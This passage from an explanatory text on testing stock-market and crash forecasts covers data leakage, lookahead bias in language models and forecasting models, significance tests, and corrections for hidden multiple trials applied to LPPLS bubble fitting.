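A rolling forecast origin uses more of the record. The origin is the last date whose prices the model may use. The analyst fits the model to months 1 to 60 and forecasts month 61, then fits it to months 1 to 61 and forecasts month 62, and continues to month 120. Some analysts keep the training window at 60 months and drop the oldest month at each step, so that the model can adapt if the market changes. Either way, each forecast uses only prices available at the time.

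The number of forecasts can overstate the amount of evidence. Two 60-day forecasts made on consecutive days share 59 days of prices, so 240 consecutive daily forecasts cover only about five separate 60-day periods. *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes that the errors of forecasts several steps ahead are correlated, which makes the effective sample much smaller than the number of windows.

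Cross-validation tests the model on every date in the series. The analyst cuts the series into, say, five blocks, fits the model to four of them, forecasts the fifth, and repeats this until every block has been forecast once. Each fit uses 80% of the data. However, most fits include prices from after the test block, and in dependent data the days on either side of a block carry information about the days inside it. The usual remedy is to drop some observations on each side of the test block before fitting.

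*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) uses pure noise to measure how misleading a forecast test can be. Li generated 3,000 independent returns and tried to forecast the sum of the next 20 from smoothed averages of past returns. The model found the most similar day in the training data and predicted that day's outcome. Because the returns are independent, the true correlation between forecast and outcome is zero.

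| Design | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, days assigned to five groups at random | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Cross-validation, five consecutive blocks | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five consecutive blocks with 20-day gaps | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Rolling origin with a 20-day gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Last 20% held out, with a 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Randomly assigning days to training and test sets fails because the day most similar to a test day is usually the one before or after it. The 20-day outcomes of two neighbouring days share 19 returns, so the model copies a nearly identical outcome. When Li excluded the 4 nearest days on each side of every test day, the false correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.07, and excluding 16 days almost eliminated it. A single split avoids this problem but gives a noisy estimate because it tests on the fewest days.

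Li also proved that every design involves a trade-off. Let α be the share of the sample in the smallest training set and β the share that serves as test data. If every fit uses only earlier data, then α + β cannot exceed 1, because the first training set must come from before the first test day. With 240 daily prices, an analyst who wants to test on 120 of them must make the first forecast from 120 or fewer. Cross-validation can exceed this limit only because some of its fits use data from after the days they are tested on.

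Whether standard cross-validation is valid for a time series depends on the model. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that it is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from the values just before it, provided the errors are uncorrelated. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, replied that some bias generally remains even then. The LPPLS model does not meet these conditions, because its input is the date and its residuals are strongly correlated. When a curve in time is fitted to prices on both sides of a block, forecasting that block only tests how well the curve fills a gap. Only the last block tests forecasts beyond the end of the window, where the errors of a flexible curve grow.

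A rolling origin is therefore the natural design for testing the LPPLS model, because it shows how the predicted end date of a bubble changes with the date of the forecast. Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren (2016), in *The timing of the popping*, fitted the model to a selection of historical bubbles and found that most of its predicted end dates were accurate but depended considerably on when the prediction was made. In a later study of one mature and two emerging markets, *Forecasting Bubble Bursts*, Sjögren, Levén and Gustavsson (2020) traced this dependence mainly to the latest price movements. The predicted date shifted with the stage of the oscillation, especially when data were limited and no clear oscillation had formed. They concluded that a single estimate without further context can be misleading.

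### Leaks through the analyst

Test data can leak into training even when the dates are kept in order. If the model forecasts the return over the next 20 days, the training example for day 100 contains prices up to day 120, so a test that starts on day 101 overlaps with it. This is why Li left a 20-day gap even in the rolling design. Rescaling a series by its average over the whole sample also causes a leak, since the average includes the test period.

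Tuning is harder to guard against. Suppose an analyst fits the LPPLS curve with ten different window lengths, compares their forecasts for 2001 to 2010 and reports the best. The forecasts for that decade are no longer out-of-sample, because the analyst used them to choose the window length. If the ten settings were equally good and their scores independent, the best one would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.

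A forecast can be tested on data that played no part in choosing the model. For example, an analyst can choose the window length using rolling-origin forecasts within the data up to 2000, then forecast 2001 to 2010 once. If the result disappoints and the analyst changes the filter and tries again, 2001 to 2010 has become tuning data, and an unbiased test requires newer prices.

The parameter ranges of the LPPLS model are a leak of this kind, because Johansen and Sornette took their typical values of m and ω from past crashes. If a filter built on those values recognises the same crashes, that is little evidence that it will recognise the next one. A clean test would derive the ranges from crashes before some date and apply them unchanged to prices after it.

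### Models that have already read the outcome

Knowledge of past crashes enters a seven-parameter curve through the researcher, but a pretrained model can already hold it in its parameters. Large language models learn from text that describes how historical episodes ended. Time series foundation models learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without refitting, so they may have trained on the same prices used to test them. If an analyst uses either kind of model to forecast the crash of 2020 from prices up to January 2020, the model may still have learned about the crash in training.

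In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, had memorized economic data. It could recall the exact level of the S&P 500 on some dates. They also asked it whether quarterly US economic growth would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time. There can be only about eight such quarters, so the 40% is a rough figure, but the drop from 98% is far too large to be bad luck.

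Hiding names and dates is not a safe remedy either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the company name, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call transcript from the furniture maker Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

A correct forecast does not show whether a language model reasoned from the news or remembered the outcome. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of Kodak, which received a government loan to make drug ingredients in July 2020. A language model rated the news as good for the stock with complete confidence, and the stock rose 318% the next day. The rating could have come from the news alone or from memory of the jump, which was widely reported. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures how much a model remembers about a company and date by asking about them without showing it the news.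 For Llama-3.3-70B, both this measure and its link with forecasting accuracy fell sharply in the year after the training data ended.

A model's memory of past outcomes can greatly inflate its results in a backtest, a test of a trading rule on past data. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, built a method that weakens the influence of this memory while a model generates its answer. Across five models and five large US stocks, the largest correction cut one model's average return within the training period by 67.1%. In 2025, which the models had not seen, the results of the three larger models hardly changed, as one would expect if the method removed the effect of memory without affecting skill.

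Forecasting models trained on numbers have the same problem, which Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) divide into direct and indirect leakage in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. Direct leakage means that a test series was in the training data. They traced 401 datasets through 22 published models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Indirect leakage can occur even when the test series was not in the training data. For example, a model trained on the German DAX index through the crash of 2020 has learned the shape of that crash and can reproduce it when forecasting the S&P 500 over the same weeks.

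Testing a pretrained model on series from its training data can inflate its scores, but it is unclear by how much. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared rain gauges that were in the training data of Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasting models, with nearby gauges that were not. The models did not forecast the gauges in their training data better. After an adjustment for how hard each gauge was to forecast, any hidden advantage was at most 5.2% of the forecasting loss, at 97.5% confidence.

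This is more reassuring for rain than for stock market crashes. Yang and colleagues also planted copies of series in training data and found that most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a series before they forecast it measurably better. They estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of the rain records about once. The weeks of a crash, by contrast, appear in hundreds of correlated price series, any of which may be in the training data. In the earlier experiment by Meyer and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise, training on correlated series from the same period changed a small model's error by about 12% on average.

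Two methods avoid the leak instead of estimating its size. One is to train models only on data up to a known date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. An analyst could test a forecast of the 2020 crash on the model whose training data end in 2019. The other method is to forecast outcomes that nobody knows yet, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic indicators before their release. Forecasters who seal or publish their crash predictions in advance rely on the same principle.

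### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast error means little without a benchmark. For a price, the usual one is the no-change forecast. A common score is

1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

which statisticians call the out-of-sample R². It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches the benchmark. Unlike the ordinary R² of a least-squares fit, it can fall far below zero.

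The extrapolation method that Laloux and colleagues tested on the S&P 500 had an average error at least twice that of the no-change forecast. Its root-mean-square monthly error, which gives more weight to the worst months, was 10.0% to 17.0% across three variants, against 3.4% for no change. The best variant therefore had an out-of-sample R² of about −7.7, where zero would match the no-change forecast. The method's inventors had also predicted that the index would fall 13% in March 1998, but it rose 5%.

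A forecast should be tested against the best simple rule for the same question. Share prices rose strongly in those years, so a random walk with drift would probably have been slightly harder to beat than a forecast of no change. For monthly or yearly stock returns, the standard benchmark is the average return up to the date of the forecast.

*An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, compared about a dozen methods, from classical statistics to neural networks, on the same cleaned data for shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and other markets. Asset returns remained nearly unforecastable for every family of methods, including the newer ones. Machine learning helped with bank indicators and with basis spreads, which are small price differences between closely related assets. The methods used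 only each series' own past, so the benchmark did not test forecasts that draw on other information.

### Is the difference more than luck?

If a model beats the benchmark by a little over 24 months, chance may be the reason. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each forecast t, the analyst computes the difference in loss

d_t = (benchmark's error)² − (model's error)²

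and averages it over the P forecasts to get d̄. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/P)

where V is the long-run variance of d_t, meaning its variance plus twice its covariances with earlier values. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1 in large samples, and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) credit its success to this simplicity, since it is in essence a t-statistic, and to its working with many measures of loss.

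The test detects very little in short samples. Suppose a model captures everything predictable in monthly returns, the benchmark captures nothing, and the errors are independent and normal. Let s be the predictable share of the variance of returns, and let d_t be the benchmark's squared error minus the model's, scaled so that the benchmark's squared error averages 1. Then d_t has mean s and variance 4s − 2s². When s is small, the mean is small relative to the standard deviation, so the test needs a long series to detect the model's advantage.

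| Predictable share of return variance | Chance of a significant result in 24 months | Months needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 298 (25 years) |
| 5% | 9% | 612 (51 years) |
| 1% | 6% | 3,120 (260 years) |

Two years of forecasts can hardly distinguish a useless model from one that predicts 5% of the variance, which would be very valuable to an investor. The useless model would still reach significance 5% of the time. Telling the two apart is even harder in practice, because a real model's parameters also have to be estimated.

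Forecasts several steps ahead are also harder to test because their errors overlap, so V includes many covariances, each estimated from a few observations. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that the estimate of V is then often negative, which is impossible for a variance and leaves DM undefined.

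### The case for using all the data

Some economists object to treating held-out data as the only real test, partly because such tests have low power. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argued that splitting a sample throws away information, and that a weak result on held-out data does not show that a strong result on the full sample was spurious. They added that researchers can search for good out-of-sample results just as they search for good fits.

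Testing a forecast only on held-out months can make a real effect harder to detect. For example, if one predictor truly accounts for 10% of the variance of monthly returns, an ordinary test on all 60 months of a 60-month series detects it about 73% of the time. If the analyst instead sets aside the last 30 months and applies the Diebold–Mariano test to them, the chance is about 14%.

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) wrote that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, but that researchers often misuse it to compare models by pretending to forecast data they already have. He argued that there are simpler and more compelling ways to compare models using the full sample.

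The argument depends on the full-sample test being valid. In the example, the analyst chose the predictor beforehand and the errors were independent. Neither is true of the LPPLS curve. Null simulations can correct for the search over parameters, but they can't easily correct for a researcher's choice of a window because a crash followed it. Held-out data protect against that hindsight, but only if they are new to the researcher.

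Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, examined variables such as the dividend yield that economists had proposed for predicting the return of shares over safe assets. Most of them would not have helped an investor forecast returns better than the historical average did. However, the test has low power, so it could have missed variables that do predict returns.

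In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer variables from 26 articles, with the data extended to the end of 2021. More than a third of the variables were no longer significant even in-sample, where tests have more power and the original data were still included. Of the rest, half did poorly out-of-sample. A few performed reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

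### Crashes as yes-or-no events

A crash forecast, unlike a price forecast, concerns an event that either happens in the stated period or does not. An alarm is a hit if a crash follows and a false alarm if none does, and a crash without an alarm is a miss. Hits alone do not show skill, because a forecaster who always predicts a crash never misses one. Gustavsson and colleagues complained in 2016 that earlier studies had shown only successful LPPLS predictions. This is true of much of the literature, though Laloux and colleagues published a failed forecast for Japanese bonds in 1999.

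The counts also depend on what qualifies as a crash. Lin and colleagues defended the LPPLS filter partly by arguing that all five bubbles it found in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 preceded well-known crashes. In a footnote, Brée and colleagues counted any fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks as a crash and found twelve in the same period. Only two of the twelve, which began in August 1987 and July 1998, were among the five that Lin and colleagues cited. By this rule the filter had two hits, three false alarms (in 1994, 1997 and 1999) and ten misses.

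Judging the two hits requires the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway in a period of the same length. With twelve crashes in 59 years, the chance that at least one starts in a given year is about 18%. If each alarm is valid for a year, the longest horizon that the filter of Lin and colleagues allowed, five alarms issued at random would score two or more hits about 23% of the time.

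The model allows bubbles to end without a crash and excludes crashes caused by outside news. Its defenders can use these exemptions to count a false alarm as a success or leave out a missed crash, so the exemptions are fair only if the forecaster applies them through a rule written down before counting hits and misses.

An alarm also needs an end date. Gustavsson and colleagues proposed treating the fitted date, t_c, as the start of a period in which the market is especially sensitive to bad news. This allows for the uncertainty in t_c, but unless the period has a stated length, a crash at any later time would confirm the forecast.

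### Error diagrams

An error diagram shows the trade-off between misses and alarms by plotting the share of events missed on the vertical axis against the share of time under alarm on the horizontal axis. A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every event and sits at the top left, and one who never lifts the alarm sits at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, because alarms that cover 20% of the days catch 20% of the events on average. A useful method lies below the line, and the closer it is to the bottom left corner, the better.

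Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, used such diagrams to test an inverted LPPLS model, in which prices fall ever faster until they rebound. They fitted the model to 11,662 windows of the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2009. From the data before 1975, they learned which features of the fits distinguished windows that pointed to a rebound from those that did not. They combined these features into a daily index between 0 and 1, and whenever the index passed a threshold, an alarm began that lasted at least 40 more days. They lowered the threshold step by step to trace the curve in the diagram. For the years after 1975, the curves lay well below the random line, and Yan and colleagues concluded that the method has strong predictive power.

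The design is a proper single split, and the diagram counts misses and alarms together, but the benchmark is weak. Yan and colleagues defined a rebound as a day whose price is the lowest of the 200 days before it and the 200 days after it, so every rebound is a 200-day low on the day it happens. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the price is at a 200-day low, and only for that day, would therefore catch every rebound without fitting a curve. In a random walk without drift, the price is at such a low on only about 4% of days, and in a rising market even less often. The rule would therefore sit almost at the perfect corner of the diagram, although it cannot tell which lows will last.

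A forecast should be compared with simple rules that use the same prices, because beating random alarms is not enough. Yan and colleagues did not report this comparison. Their diagrams also concern rebounds, so they are not direct evidence about crashes.

The obvious simple rule for predicting crashes is to expect one after a large price rise. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) found 40 cases since 1926 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of them, a fall of 40% or more followed within two years. Larger run-ups made a crash more likely, but average returns afterwards were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept climbing. Selling after every doubling would have avoided many crashes without raising an investor's average return.

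This figure comes from industries, which swing more than whole markets, so it does not carry over to the S&P 500 or the Hang Seng. But the LPPLS filter also selects steep, accelerating rises, so its alarms should be compared with those of a rule based only on the size of the rise. For an industry whose shares have just doubled in this way, an alarm that is right half the time is no more informative than the doubling itself.

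## What if many curves, windows and rules were tried?

The best-scoring of ten equally good window lengths looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, and the exaggeration grows with the number of tries. Statisticians have several corrections for this, but all of them depend on a record of what the analyst tried, which researchers studying crashes rarely keep.

### The best of many worthless scores

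Suppose N forecasting rules have no skill, and each rule's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is below some value x only if all N scores are. That has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score is below x. As N grows this probability shrinks, so the highest score moves up. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate its average as

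E_N ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that one score in N exceeds on average.

| Worthless rules tried | Average best score | Chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | nearly 100% |

The approximation is slightly high for small N (the exact figure for ten rules is 1.54). Because the average grows slowly with N, a rough count of trials is enough. Mistaking 1,000 trials for 100 lowers the threshold by only 0.7 standard deviations.

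Real trials are seldom independent, since two windows that share most of their prices give similar results. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) suggests that the same correlation ρ between every pair of rules may describe many searches better than independence. The average best score is then √(1 − ρ) times E_N. With ρ = 0.9, the best of 100 scores averages about 0.8, roughly the same as the best of three independent scores.

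### How long a backtest has to be

Investors usually score a trading rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A rule that earns 6% a year above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 15% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

Over y years, the average annual return of a worthless rule has a standard error of σ/√y, where σ is the standard deviation of its annual returns. Dividing by σ gives the standard error of its Sharpe ratio, 1/√y. The best of N worthless rules therefore has an average Sharpe ratio of E_N/√y. Setting this equal to a target S and solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

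y = (E_N / S)²

If none of the rules has any skill, the best of 10 is expected to show an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 on 2.5 years of data, the best of 100 on 6.4 years, and the best of 1,000 on 10.6 years. With five years of data, the limit is 45 rules, because the expected maximum of 45 independent standard normal draws is about 2.24, the square root of 5. Bailey and colleagues say that an analyst who tries more is almost guaranteed to find a rule with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and no skill.

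The limit of 45 is lenient, however. Among 45 worthless rules, the best has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, and the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is 44%. To keep that chance at 5%, the analyst could try only four rules. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

The formula depends on the number of rules tried, so even a simple rule can overfit badly. Seven yes-or-no settings make 128 versions of a rule, and if these were independent, the best would have, on average, a Sharpe ratio of 2.6 over one year.

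Picking the best rule can also do harm. Bailey and colleagues simulated rules whose cumulative gains followed random walks, and the rules that did best in the backtest had later Sharpe ratios centred on zero. When the cumulative gains instead tended to return to a fixed level, the best rules in the backtest tended to do worst afterwards.

### Four corrections

The econometrician Halbert White published the Reality Check in 2000. It tests whether the best of all the rules tried beats a benchmark, such as the no-change forecast, by more than luck would explain.

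1. Compute each rule's average daily gain over the benchmark and note the highest.
2. Subtract from each rule's daily gains their own average, so that no rule has an advantage any more.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, using the same days for every rule, and note the highest average gain in it.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose highest average is at least as large as the real one.

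Because every rule uses the same days, the artificial histories keep the correlations between rules, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate how many trials were independent. According to *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), Sullivan and colleagues used a bootstrap in 1999 to judge trading rules against the full set of rules they came from.

Step 2 resets the average of a rule that lost heavily to zero, as if the rule might be as good as the benchmark, so adding hopeless rules makes it harder for good ones to pass. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability leaves clearly bad rules at their poor averages and divides each rule's average by its standard error. If ten plausible rules are tested with 990 hopeless ones, all independent and equally variable, the winner has to beat a typical best score of about 1.5 standard errors under Hansen's test and about 3.2 under White's.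 *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) also reports that Hansen's version has more power.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, measure how often the best-performing rule in one part of the data performs poorly in the rest. They cut the period into 16 equal blocks, choose eight, find the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio in those eight, and rank it against the other rules in the remaining eight. They repeat this for all 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from 16. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these choices in which the selected rule ranks below the median in the remaining blocks.

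In one example, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices from a random walk and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and the direction of the bet, for 8,800 combinations in all. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by an ordinary test of that one rule, the probability that it had no skill was below 1%. The probability of backtest overfitting was 55%, about what pure luck would give. They then added a real gain to the first five trading days of each month. The best rule now had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the probability of backtest overfitting fell to 13%. The measure clearly separates the two cases, but the 5% cutoff they call customary would have rejected the real effect too. The probability can also be high when all the rules are good and none stands out.

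The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner with the best result that luck would produce. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct both for multiple trials and for returns that are not normally distributed. The bar is

SR₀ = √V × E_N

where N is the number of independent trials and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The deflated ratio is the probability

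Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

where SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per day, T is the number of daily returns, and γ₃ and γ₄ are their skewness and kurtosis, which measure lopsidedness and the frequency of extreme days. A rule that earns a little on most days and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness. This enlarges the denominator, so the rule needs a higher Sharpe ratio to reach the same probability.

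For a rule with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years and normal returns, the probability is 99% if the analyst tried only that rule, 50% if it was the best of 45 independent rules, and 15% if it was the best of 1,000.

When many strategies are tried on a short sample, the Sharpe ratio needed to pass a test that corrects for those trials can be unrealistically high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading strategies, deflated its results to account for 545 recorded trials. With only 139 test days, the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year. According to *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, true ratios are not expected to be much above 2.5 a year. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a strategy lacks skill.

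### When failed trials leave no record

The corrections require different information from the analyst.

| Correction | Needed from every trial | If failed trials are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | daily gains over the benchmark | p-value too low |
| Superior predictive ability | daily gains over the benchmark | p-value too low, though hopeless rules matter little |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | daily returns | wrong ranking, usually too optimistic |
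| Deflated Sharpe ratio | number of independent trials and spread of their Sharpe ratios | bar too low |

Leaving out failures distorts the deflated Sharpe ratio by lowering the count N and narrowing the spread V. Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials makes the probability of backtest overfitting too low, but the opposite can happen. If no rule has skill and the analyst deletes those with the worst full-period results, the survivors that did best in one half will tend to have done worse in the other, which raises the probability.

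Bailey and colleagues compare unreported trials to a mail fraud. A manager sends forecasts to 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month after that, the manager writes only to those who received the correct forecast, again splitting them in half. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and none of them knows about the other 10,230.

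Automated searches for trading strategies increase the number of trials, but the software can also record them. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had AI language models propose strategies in a system that logged every one it evaluated. Across two models and searches of up to 100 candidates, none of the strategies passed the full evaluation, but holding the market did. Gencay also planted a rule that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the overfitting test, since these corrections account for luck in selection but not for leaked data.

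### Hidden trials in crash fitting

Most hidden trials in studies of the LPPLS model are choices the researcher makes while looking at the prices. In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, Brée and Joseph reconstructed these choices for eight Hang Seng crashes Johansen and Sornette had studied. Johansen answered their questions and gave them his fitting program.

They first set a rule for what counts as a crash. A peak qualifies if no price in the previous 262 weekdays was higher and the index then falls by at least 25% within 60 weekdays. This rule finds all eight crashes and one more, in 1981. Tightening the rule enough to exclude 1981 would also exclude 1978, 1994 and 1997. The 1981 bubble lasted only seven months, but Johansen and Sornette had fitted a six-month bubble before the 1971 crash. The best fit to the 1981 bubble has m = 2.41 and ω = 3.02, far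 from the published values, so leaving it out made the pattern look more regular.

Johansen and Sornette also chose where each window started, and they moved the start forward for half of the eight bubbles. For the 1987 crash they skipped 20 months containing two smaller bubbles whose peaks might count as crashes under another definition. Brée and Joseph found this shift understandable, but Johansen and Sornette still made it by eye.

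Researchers also choose between the price and its logarithm. The derivation gives the log price. Johansen and Sornette recommended using the price if a crash removes a share of its excess over fundamental value. Their argument requires the rise during the bubble to be small compared with the excess at its start, which would mean a negative fundamental value if the price more than doubles. The price more than doubled in six of the eight bubbles, and Johansen and Sornette fitted the price rather than its logarithm in five of those six. The choice can change the fitted curve a lot. For the 1973 crash, the best fit to the log price has ω = 11.1 and the best fit to the price has ω = 1.45, although both values lie outside the published range.

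The ranges for m and ω came from fits to past crashes, including these eight. Brée and Joseph added the crashes of 1981, 2000 and 2007 and counted 7 of the 11 inside the ranges. They counted 1971 among the seven, although its ω of 4.3 is slightly below the published minimum of 4.8. Only the three added crashes can test the ranges, because they weren't used to set them, and only 2007 fell inside. Brée and Joseph note that the fit put the 2007 crash on the right day, but their window ran up to the peak, so this was not a forecast made in advance.

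The ranges 0.33 ± 0.18 and 6.36 ± 1.56 look like averages plus or minus one standard deviation. If so, about a third of genuine bubbles should fall outside each range, and 7 of 11 is not a poor result. But that would not explain the worst cases, such as the best fit for 2000, where ω = 18.35 is more than seven standard deviations from the average.

The count also depends on which fit the researcher accepts. For 1980 and 2000, Brée and Joseph found other fits inside the ranges, with typical errors only about 5% larger than the best fit. Accepting these would have raised the count from seven to nine. Johansen and Sornette discarded fits with m of 1 or more during the search, but Brée and Joseph argue that a best fit with such an m should count against the model.

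Combining two definitions of a crash, two start dates, price or log price, and narrow or wide parameter ranges gives 16 versions of the analysis. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern in noise, at least one would find it 56% of the time. The versions share most of their prices, so the true figure is lower, but nobody can calculate it without a record of the choices. Simulating one fixed procedure on pattern-free prices does not account for these choices. Brée and colleagues also mention that dropping a few data points can change a diagnosis from bubble to no bubble.

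### What happened to published predictors

The best evidence on how much hidden trials distort financial research comes from a different kind of forecast. Since the 1970s, economists have published hundreds of characteristics, such as a low price relative to earnings, that seem to identify shares with higher average returns. The usual test is to buy the shares that rank highest on the characteristic, sell short those that rank lowest (a bet that they will fall), and measure the average difference in returns.

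The economists Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued in 2016 that, after allowing for the number of tests, a new predictor needs a t-statistic (the average return divided by the standard error of that average) above about 3 instead of the usual 2. They concluded that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Harvey and Liu had earlier proposed, in *Backtesting* (2013), a "haircut" that reduces a reported Sharpe ratio according to the number of tests behind it.

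McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 predictors of stock returns after their original samples ended. Average returns were 26% lower than in the original samples during the period before publication, and 58% lower after publication. They treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because some investors may have learned of the predictors before publication. They attribute the other 32 points to investors trading on the published research, which is a real change in the market rather than a statistical error. The 26% estimate is imprecise because the periods before publication lasted only about four years. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put its standard error at about ten percentage points, so data mining could account for anywhere from zero to 46% of the original returns.

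Chen and Zimmermann are more optimistic about the literature than Harvey, Liu and Zhu. They rebuilt 207 published predictors and found t-statistics that matched the originals on average. The t-statistic was above 4 for 74 of them. A worthless predictor exceeds 4 about once in 16,000 tries, so getting 74 by luck alone would have taken more than a million unreported failures. They estimate that publication bias accounts for 10% to 15% of the reported returns. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) also found that most of the predictors they rebuilt were statistically significant, and their estimates of the bias were similarly small.

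Chen (2021) gives a simple argument for this view in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*. If every predictor were worthless, about 5% would have a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. In a set of 29,000 strategies built mechanically from company accounts, 33% did. Luck can therefore explain at most 5/33, or 15%, of the strategies that passed this threshold. Chen reasons that researchers guided by theory should do at least as well as a mechanical search. A refined calculation lowers the 15% limit to 9%.

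The same calculation applied to the figures of Harvey, Liu and Zhu gives a similar result. Chen traces the disagreement to the word "false". A predictor with a t-statistic of 2.5 falls below a hurdle of 3, but it may still be real, because missing the hurdle shows only that the evidence is too weak for the stricter test. Even a real average return in past data may not continue. Chen cites later research in which published strategies were no longer profitable in recent years after trading costs.

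Newer predictors also seem to hold up less well. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the asset manager Capital Fund Management (CFM), reports that the drop in Sharpe ratio after the original sample is five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. This could be because investors copy newer predictors faster or because researchers search more heavily for them. Other variables that help predict the drop are directly related to overfitting.

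The reassuring results do not extend to forecasts of the whole market. Chen and Zimmermann note that tests of share predictors use the same data and highly standardized methods, which leaves researchers little room for hidden choices. They find that forecasts of the overall return on shares, including those that Welch and Goyal re-examined, replicate poorly and show much larger publication bias, though this evidence comes from only two surveys. Crash fitting is more like forecasting the whole market than testing share predictors, since it has a few dozen events and no standard choice of window, price scale or parameter range.

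## Did crash forecasts published in advance come true?

An advance forecast is a dated prediction that forecasters publish, or seal for later release, before anyone knows the outcome. It avoids most of the hidden choices that distort fits to past crashes, since nobody can shift the fitting window to suit a crash that has not happened yet. But someone still has to choose which forecasts to include and what counts as a hit, and forecasters have often done this after seeing the prices.

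### Bonds in 1995 and shares in 1997

In May 1995, Sornette privately warned of an autumn crash in Japanese government bonds. The crash did not happen, and the warning was not published until 1999, in an article by Laloux and colleagues. They brought it up because two physics papers from 1998 had presented a bet on the October 1997 fall, which paid five to one, as proof that log-periodic forecasts work, without mentioning the bond forecast.

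A group of physicists that included Marcel Ausloos and Nicolas Vandewalle announced a crash forecast in the magazine *Tendances* on 18 September 1997. The S&P 500 fell by almost 7% on 27 October, and Laloux and colleagues accepted that the forecast was correct.

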